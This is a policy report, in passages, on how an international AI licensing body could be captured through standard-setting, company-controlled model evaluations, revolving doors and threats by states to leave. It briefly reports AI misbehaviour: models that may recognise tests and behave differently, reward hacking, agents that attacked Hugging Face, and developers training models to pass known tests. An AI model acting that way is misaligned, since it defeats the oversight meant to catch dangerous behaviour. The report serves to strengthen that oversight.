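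In 2021 the IMO's Assembly approved the organisation's main constitutional reform since these reports, an amendment that would enlarge the Council from 40 to 52 members if two thirds of the member states accept it. The Council supervises the organisation between Assembly sessions. The amendment does not deal with company delegates, so each state could still give its place in the technical committees to a company.

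### Why some countries' firms win

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli asked why firms from some countries get more of what they want from international standards. Firms that lose have to pay to redesign products or change how they work, and the winners avoid that expense. Büthe and Mattli argue that a firm's success depends less on its country's wealth or technical lead than on how well the country's domestic institutions fit the international ones.

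ISO and IEC accept one position from each country. In most of Europe, a single national body collects companies' views, settles their differences and tells them about new proposals. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates only loosely. American firms therefore tend to hear about proposals later and find it harder to agree on a position. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies and found support for this explanation in product standards. In accounting, where the United States had one dominant rule-maker and Europe had many national traditions, they found that American firms were better placed. National power alone does not easily explain why the same country did well in one field and badly in the other.

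AI weakens this account's assumption that a firm depends mainly on its home country's standards body. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee, but can influence how the committee reaches it. A well-organised national body in Europe may therefore help an American company with an office there as much as it helps local firms.

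Büthe and Mattli's point about early information still applies to late entrants. A state without a working AI committee may have a full vote on the final standard but learn about the proposal only after others have settled its structure, so its companies would have less chance to shape the text.

### A standard that only the largest firms can meet

Suppose a licence requires developers to protect model weights, and the technical standard requires them to own a secure data centre of a certain design. The building costs $400 million. A company that spends $20 billion a year on AI would pay 2 percent of one year's spending, and may already have such a building. A late entrant that spends $1 billion a year would pay 40 percent. The established company could bring about its rival's exclusion just by describing its own security as good practice.

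The high cost alone would not prove capture, because some models may need that building. It matters more whether a cheaper method would protect the weights equally well. The standard could instead require a system to withstand a break-in attempt by an independent team with a stated budget and time limit. The late entrant could then rent space in a secure facility or use a different design.

Less obvious requirements can have the same effect. A standard might require a safety team of a fixed size, or two years of incident records, which only a company with a product already on the market would have. Under a useful rule in the Commission's checklist for European standards, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. An AI body could not always follow this rule, because a model's safety depends partly on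 how its developer operates it, but it could require the drafters to justify each exception.

The costs of following standards are already a concern in Europe. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) warn that the AI Act's standards could keep start-ups out of the market, and that companies need at least twelve months to implement them. They also criticise unequal influence in the committees that write the standards. Kilian sits on the board of a German AI association and runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has an interest in lighter rules for start-ups but may also gain from testing requirements.

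The European disputes have been more about leniency than exclusion. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants preferred standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. But a lenient standard can still keep out rivals. If it requires a lot of paperwork but no difficult test, a large company with a compliance department can get a licence for a dangerous model, while a small company with a safer model struggles to complete the application.

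### Safeguards for standard-setting

Paying for participation helps experts who have no employer with an interest in sending them. The EU gives about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups in all standard-setting, not only for AI. The small-business organisation now leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation contributed to that standard from the beginning. The Commission acknowledges that all four still find it hard to take part in international work.

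An AI licensing body could pay 40 independent experts $200,000 a year each. The total would be $8 million a year, or 8 percent of the $100 million budget in the earlier example. Half the places could go to experts from states without frontier developers. The payment should cover time spent drafting as well as travel to meetings, since so few participants do the drafting.

Balance rules limit the share of votes that any one interest can hold. ANSI's rules for American safety standards normally allow no category of members more than a third of the seats on the body that approves a standard. If JTC 21 applied that limit to the people in the LinkedIn sample, and counted consultants as industry, only 32 of the 78 could keep their seats. Limiting votes would make more sense than limiting attendance, because the committee could still hear from everyone with useful knowledge. The rule should count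 all of a company's employees as one participant, whichever country sends them, or a multinational could avoid the limit through its branches.

Balance is easier to arrange for leadership positions. In November 2026, the advisory forum for the AI Act elected two co-chairs, one for commercial members and one for non-commercial members (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A licensing body could appoint convenors and editors in pairs in the same way.

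Neither rule works unless participants disclose their employers, and consultants their clients. The online platform that JTC 21 uses shows only which national body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply its expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would bar companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good objection to excluding people with conflicts, but not to naming their employers. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), published on 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness. The courts have not decided whether the public has a right to see minutes and lists of participants, as she noted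 in a letter to the Commission in April.

Public drafts let outsiders find mistakes, but this helps only if the drafters have to correct them. To make up for lost time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, it now skips the final vote, and comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. A university could therefore point out a serious flaw and still see the flawed text become the accepted way to obey the law. A licensing body should publish an answer to every substantial comment before a standard takes effect. It would have to keep some test questions secret, but it could still publish what each test is meant to measure.

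The strongest safeguard is final approval by a public authority that knows enough to reject a draft. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials and researchers reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. This review and the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 show that an authority can overrule a draft that large companies support. National governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Commission approves it.

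The Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite it, and a rejection leaves companies without one as deadlines approach. The AI Act therefore allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. The industry groups' *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* opposes a wider proposal on such specifications, warning of a "parallel structure" that would weaken the partnership between industry and public authorities. But without a substitute, an authority may have to choose between a weak standard and none. A licensing body could keep a small drafting staff to prepare a temporary specification whenever a standards committee is late or its standard fails review.

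The IMO's experience shows that approval by governments offers little protection if a company's employee represents the government. A licensing body could let member states bring company experts to explain technical points, but allow only public officials who receive no pay from an applicant or its consultants to negotiate and vote on the standards.

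## Licence tests that depend on the companies being tested

A licensing body with good written criteria still has to find out whether a particular model meets them. The applicant holds the model, the records of its training, the computers that can run it and most of the people able to judge it. A road-safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it, but a body that licenses models before release has to ask the developer for access. The developer can therefore influence the decision by choosing what the testers see.

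Until recently, outside testers often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which tests models for deception, cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo would gain work from deeper testing, but the incident supports its argument because the problem arose much earlier in development than any final test.

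### One evaluation from request to report

In November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which sets out the terms of a six-week evaluation at OpenAI. No licence depends on the result, but a licensing body's test would go through much the same stages, and the company can influence each of them.

Testers' dependence on companies starts with the choice of what to test. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. A company that helps choose what is tested can steer testers away from areas where it expects to do badly.

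OpenAI must then approve each member of the team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a harsh critic.

The company also supplies the model. OpenAI will give Transluce a handful of models, including at least one that it uses only internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers of an earlier model, o3, had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and the released version may behave differently. A licensing body could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and later check that the company released the same ones.

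Short tests tend to understate what a model can do, because testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

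During the evaluation, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also provides the on-site computers. A licence applicant that supplies the computers may be able to see which tests the evaluators run, and could later train a model to pass them.

OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models, even though these may be the most capable. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. A licensing body would also need the full version, because otherwise it would be relying on evidence the applicant had edited.

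In an earlier investigation, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack and saw more than a thousand logs of the agents' activity. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), they changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. They said that, apart from the omissions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, and they praised the access they had received. Without seeing both drafts, readers cannot tell whether the changes corrected mistakes or softened criticism.

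### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise about access. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies had privately sought significant control over publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) dates these demands to at least 5 October and adds that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

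A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions of sensitive findings. But it told Reuters that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by firms new to the work while those firms learn how its models behave.

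On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a warning published after the model's release may come too late.

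| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Company's control over the report | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |

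Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

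Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals limited its conclusions. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

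METR's work at Anthropic shows how deeper access can help outsiders check a company's claims. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of the report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nobody outside the company could have made that correction from the public report alone. But readers still had to trust METR's judgement, because much of the evidence was redacted.

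### Consent and legal right

Anthropic and OpenAI grant this access voluntarily. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. An evaluator that wants to be invited to test a company's next model has a reason to avoid a serious dispute over the current one, even if the company doesn't pay it. Transluce, for example, accepts no payment from OpenAI but hopes for broader access in 2027.

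The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its powers to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require technical access, including to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that these powers don't cover a model it uses only internally.

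A licensing body could go further and refuse to consider an application until the company gave it the access it requested. The body would not have to prove that the company had broken a rule, and each week of delay would hurt the company more than the body.

Evaluators who have legal authority and work inside a company may still not be independent of it. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and found that its staff deferred too much to them. People who work beside a company's employees every day may come to share their view of what is normal.

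### What experts told Wei and colleagues

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They asked which policy outcomes would amount to capture and how companies tried to bring them about. The experts most often named these channels:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
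| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Just over half of the experts mentioned information management, which would include a company choosing what a tester may see. Deference to status could also matter, if an inspector hesitates to contradict a famous researcher at the company. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others.

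These counts show how many experts raised each channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and the researchers chose them for their knowledge, not at random. Experts are also more likely to notice public lobbying than a document a company never handed over, so the study may understate the information problem. It covered American policymaking, where no frontier licence existed, and companies could favour different channels once officials started ruling on individual models.

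### People who change sides

The public institutes that test AI have recruited from the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the American institute in 2024, had led alignment research at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, moved the other way, joining Anthropic in 2025.

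These individual cases do not show that anyone did a company a favour, how many employees move, or how the moves affect test results. Better evidence comes from the US patent office, which decides on applications every day. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Those patents also tended to be of lower quality, judging by later citations. This supports the suspicion that examiners were lenient towards possible employers.

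By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms defending companies had, on the whole, enforced the rules more aggressively. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning difficult cases. An AI inspector might likewise build a reputation by finding dangerous behaviour that others missed, but only if the results became public.

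Nonprofit evaluators have similar ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The ties are a conflict of interest, although METR did publicly correct Anthropic's account of its research speed.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

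American aviation shows the risk of a regulator relying on the company it oversees for both testing and information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf, while Boeing still pays them. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

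A US House committee investigated how the aircraft had obtained its certificate. Its final report, in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and found the result "catastrophic". Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

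Delegation also has advantages. It lets a regulator use engineers who know the aircraft, and American airlines became very safe while the FAA relied on it. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. But the 737 MAX shows how hard it is to delegate safely when the regulator depends on the company to say which parts of a design are new or dangerous. The FAA never saw the results that could have led it to examine the software more closely.

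An AI licensing body would face the same difficulty if it let developers run the tests and read only the summaries. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and forbade managers to interfere with them, but Boeing still employs these people.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. Factories there had to commission pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

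The 233 factories received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings at the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The remaining 240 factories continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of the factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread among factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

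The factories were randomly divided into two groups that were otherwise alike, so this is unusually strong evidence that the reform worked. But the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. A body that adopted only central payment could not expect the same improvement.

AI tests are also harder to get right than measurements of smoke. The Gujarat auditors knew how to take a correct reading but often had a reason not to report it. Two honest AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and both may miss an ability that nobody has learned to test for. The reform does more to correct dishonesty and the wish to please a client than to make up for knowledge that all evaluators lack.

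### Safeguards for AI evaluations

AI companies currently choose their own evaluators. If a licensing body assigned them instead, an evaluator could not lose future work by displeasing one company. The body could pick at random from the evaluators qualified for each test, but few organisations have the skills. Reuters reports that companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working for two of them at once. Under that rule, ten companies applying at the same time would need ten separate teams, and the body might have no choice about whom to send.

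Paying evaluators centrally would remove another source of pressure on them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models, although Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but no such fund exists. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A licensing body could set those standards and pay evaluators from dues or licence fees.

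Repeat tests are more practical for AI than for factories, because so few companies would apply for a licence. If the licensing body re-checked a random fifth of the results, there would be a 67 percent chance of it re-checking at least one of five falsified results. With five to ten applicants, the body could repeat part of every evaluation. A second team should also design some new tests, since repeating the same ones would miss the same problems.

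For these tests, the body needs computing power that the applicant does not control. Renting a thousand advanced chips for a year at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $26 million, more than a quarter of the $100 million budget in the earlier example. Moving a model's weights to the body's own data centre would give thieves another target. As with mixed inspection teams, the body could instead use its own machines on the developer's site, which would also keep the tests secret.

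The body would also have to pay nearly as much as AI companies do, or its best evaluators would leave after learning the work. Nonprofits can raise substantial sums for this purpose; METR reported in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. But a licensing body that relied on evaluators paid for by donors would depend on those donors.

Waiting periods could reduce the temptation that Tabakovic and Wollmann found. American law already makes senior bank examiners wait one year after leaving before they take a job with a bank they supervised. An AI body could adopt a similar rule for inspectors, and bar new recruits from handling their former employers' applications for two years. The paid two-year break suggested earlier for the body's own staff would protect it better but cost more.

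Employees can reveal what a test misses if the law protects them. The treaty could require every member state to forbid retaliation against anyone who gives the licensing body information about a safety risk, and to override confidentiality agreements that prevent such disclosures. Employees would also need a way to reach inspectors without their employer's knowledge. By contrast, Apollo's terms at OpenAI require it to tell the company before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who comes forward. An anonymous report may be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors should use it to decide what to examine and then look for independent evidence.

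### The security objection

Companies argue that wider access makes leaks more likely. An evaluator could take training methods to a rival, and every additional account gives hackers another way in. The risk is real, as two security incidents that METR reported in 2026 show. Attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

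Evaluators who work on site with company equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, do not need to carry files away, which answers much of this objection. The companies have also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work. That could stop someone from copying a file, but it would discourage employees from speaking openly. An access audit, as already suggested for inspectors, would offer similar protection without a manager in the room.

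Secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding information from the licensing body than from the public. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as valuable can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. If a company may withhold anything it calls a trade secret, it can withhold evidence that would lead the body to refuse it a licence. The body could receive the complete report under strict confidentiality, while the public received a version with narrow redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A licensing body should make that decision itself. It should redact only information in categories set before the test begins, such as instructions for building a weapon or details that would let a rival copy a training method,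 and not test scores that are merely embarrassing.

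## Threats to leave and informal pressure

A licensing body could have equal votes, a secure income and honest tests and still give way to a state whose membership it needs. If the United States left, the body would lose authority over most of the models it was created to license. The other members would know this, so an American official might get a ruling changed just by mentioning that the country might leave. The United States could also stay and ignore the ruling, or set up a rival organisation.

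### A bargain between strong and weak members

*Controlling Institutions* (2011), by the political scientist Randall Stone, develops a theory of why governments put up with this. His *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013) summarises the theory and distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats, and determines what an organisation does in ordinary times. A state has structural power when it has a good alternative to membership and taking it would harm the remaining members. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for example by lobbying the organisation's head. Powerful states are better informed and have easier access to key staff, and other governments often defer to them to avoid a quarrel over something that matters little at home.

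Stone's argument has five steps:

1. A state with a good alternative cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage its interests, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker states have poorer alternatives, so others believe their promises.
2. The weaker members want the strong state to take part, because cooperation is worth less without it.
3. They therefore let it take temporary control when a decision affects it strongly. In return, they get more say over ordinary decisions than their own power would earn them.
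4. Each intervention costs the strong state something, usually bad publicity. The cost must be high enough to keep interference from becoming routine, but low enough that the strong state does not leave.
5. Weaker members will leave if the whole arrangement becomes worse for them than staying outside. Stone defines legitimacy in terms of voluntary participation, so the strong state can interfere only as much as the others will tolerate.

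Governments rarely write this bargain down. An invented example shows how it limits both sides. Suppose a small state gains 3 points from membership in an ordinary year and loses 7 in a year when the strong state interferes. It gains overall as long as interference happens in fewer than three years out of ten. Suppose also that membership is worth 5 points more to the strong state than leaving. It would be bluffing if it threatened to leave over a 4-point loss from a ruling, but it would leave over a 20-point loss unless the other members exempted it. In practice, the other members cannot see these figures, and the strong state gains by exaggerating its losses.

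Some organisations are easier to interfere with than others. Stone argues that informal influence is easy at the IMF because its decisions are opaque and its Executive Board is weak. Judges are harder to influence because they must justify their rulings with legal reasoning. An AI licensing body would have many officials with wide discretion, who could do favours without explaining them.

### Evidence for the theory, and what would count against it

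Stone predicts that the United States will leave most IMF loans alone and press for exceptions only when the borrower matters to it and urgently needs the money. He tested this on the Fund's records of loan conditions, including which ones it waived and when it suspended a programme. He also used the IMF's archives, interviews with its staff and directors, and five financial crises, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that temporary members of the UN Security Council received about 30 percent fewer loan conditions. This also fits Stone's account, because voting shares at the IMF cannot explain it.

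Other researchers find informal practices in many organisations but disagree about the cause. Most of the studies in a collection that Stone introduced in 2013 concluded that these practices serve powerful countries. In one exception, Kleine argued that European Union governments depart from the formal voting rules mainly to help each other with political difficulties at home. Morrison found that the World Bank had become less inclined to favour developing countries that sat on its board. He credited reforms that the United States and other donors had promoted through informal influence, so such influence doesn't always make an organisation less fair.

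The theory would be weakened if strong states routinely interfered in minor matters without losing anyone's cooperation, or if they regularly obeyed rulings that seriously harmed them when they had a good alternative. Legitimacy is harder to test, because the interference can be called tolerable if the weaker members stay and excessive if they leave. A fair test would require measuring each state's alternatives before the dispute began.

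### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives each member state one vote. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the members, with American support, reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005.

By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani to leave. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States first worked quietly with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea and approached Brazil about his departure. It then asked Bustani to resign, and he refused. American officials accused him of mismanaging the OPCW's money and exceeding his role, for example by offering his inspectors for work in Iraq. The OPCW was carrying out only 55 percent of the inspections planned for that year. Bustani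 blamed an inadequate budget that he said the United States had imposed.

Both the United States and Bustani had a case. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes Trevor Findlay, who then ran a research centre on arms verification. He called the American campaign "ham fisted" and held the United States partly responsible for the OPCW's condition because it had not paid its dues. But he also thought the OPCW's management and transparency "leave a lot to be desired". Bustani maintained that the United States objected to his independence and his diplomatic approaches to Iraq. He told the members that one state had tried to make him hand over every inspection report.

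The United States lost a first vote in the Executive Council and won a second among the whole membership a month later.

| | Executive Council, March 2002 | All members, April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Threshold | Two thirds of all 41 Council members | Two thirds of votes cast for or against |
| Votes needed | 28 | 37 |
| Result | Failed | Bustani dismissed |

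The difference in voting thresholds decided the outcome. Only a third of the OPCW's 145 members voted to dismiss its director, José Bustani. If the Council's rule had applied to the second vote, the United States would have needed 97 votes. Even under the rule the members used, Bustani would have kept his post if 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted no.

Money probably influenced some of these votes. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and an OPCW official quoted by Brugger said it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. After the vote, an American official indicated that the United States would pay what it owed sooner. Observers speculated that some governments had supported the motion to protect the budget, but others may have agreed with the criticisms.

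Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision and therefore outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It found that the members had "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States, and that the official reasons were "extremely vague". It did not decide whether Washington had threatened to withhold money.

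The tribunal held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, so members cannot end it whenever they like. They could do so in exceptional cases of grave misconduct, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the director's defence. The tribunal set aside the dismissal of Bustani, who had not asked for his job back, and ordered the OPCW to pay his salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs.

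The United States had removed the director 15 months before the ruling, and the OPCW paid the compensation from a budget that all its members fund. His successors knew that a large contributor had ended a director's term in less than three months. They could still have ruled against Washington, so one dismissal does not prove lasting control.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States announced its departure from WHO and UNESCO in 2025. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 more organisations, 35 of them outside the UN system (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The list included the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International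 Organizations*). The State Department called the bodies redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests. The American Society of International Law reported that reviews of other organisations were continuing.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries on energy, shows what a member state can achieve by threatening to leave. The United States supplies about a quarter of the agency's funding, and American officials objected to its scenario for reaching net zero emissions worldwide by 2050. In November 2025 the agency's annual outlook restored a "Current Policies Scenario", dropped five years earlier, in which demand for oil and gas keeps growing. The Express Tribune's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026) reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, praised this change but in February 2026 gave the agency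 about a year to abandon net zero, which the outlook still included.

Ministers ended their meeting that month without a joint communiqué for the first time since 2017. The chair's summary mentioned net zero once and referred to climate change much less than the 2024 communiqué, though it recorded that a "large majority" of ministers stressed the energy transition. EU leaders defended the agency as a "trusted pillar", according to Euronews (2026). Wright repeated the threat in September, saying, "We're either going to reform the IEA or we will leave the IEA" (Offshore Engineer, *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues*, 2026).

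Beer (2026) writes in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that four of the five scenarios in the November 2026 outlook show only incremental reductions in fossil fuel demand. The outlook again includes a chapter titled *The Current Policies Scenario* (IEA, 2026).

The timing suggests that pressure worked but does not prove it. Forecasters have good reasons to show what would happen if governments adopted no new policies, and the IEA had published such a scenario for years before anyone threatened the agency. The wording of the ministers' summary is clearer evidence of a concession, because most of those present disagreed with the American position.

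WHO could make no such bargain after the United States left. It lost money and staff, and the United States lost its vote. A government can also remain a member and pay only for the work it likes. *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026) argues that Washington is pulling the UN apart by supporting some functions and letting others decline. An agency that is useful to a leading state has only limited protection. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes funding limits on two non-proliferation agencies that the State Department had identified as directly advancing national security.

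Stone's theory explains the IEA dispute better than it explains the 66 withdrawals. A strong state that can obtain exceptions should usually prefer to stay, and it is hard to believe that all 66 organisations had just damaged an urgent American interest. Perhaps the US government thought these bodies were worth too little to bargain over, or wanted to please voters at home. Either way, the founders of a licensing body could make large concessions to a leading state and still see it leave after an election.

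### What leading AI states could do outside the body

A leading state can already restrict its own developers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the resulting arrangements a licensing system in practice. The United States therefore does not need an international body to stop an American model, and could block one even if the body had licensed it.

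The same power would not let the United States inspect a Chinese data centre. National controls are a good substitute for membership if a government worries mainly about its own companies, but not if it worries about a rival's. If China would admit inspectors only under an international agreement, an American threat to leave would be less credible the more Washington feared Chinese models. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese threat to leave if Beijing fears American models.

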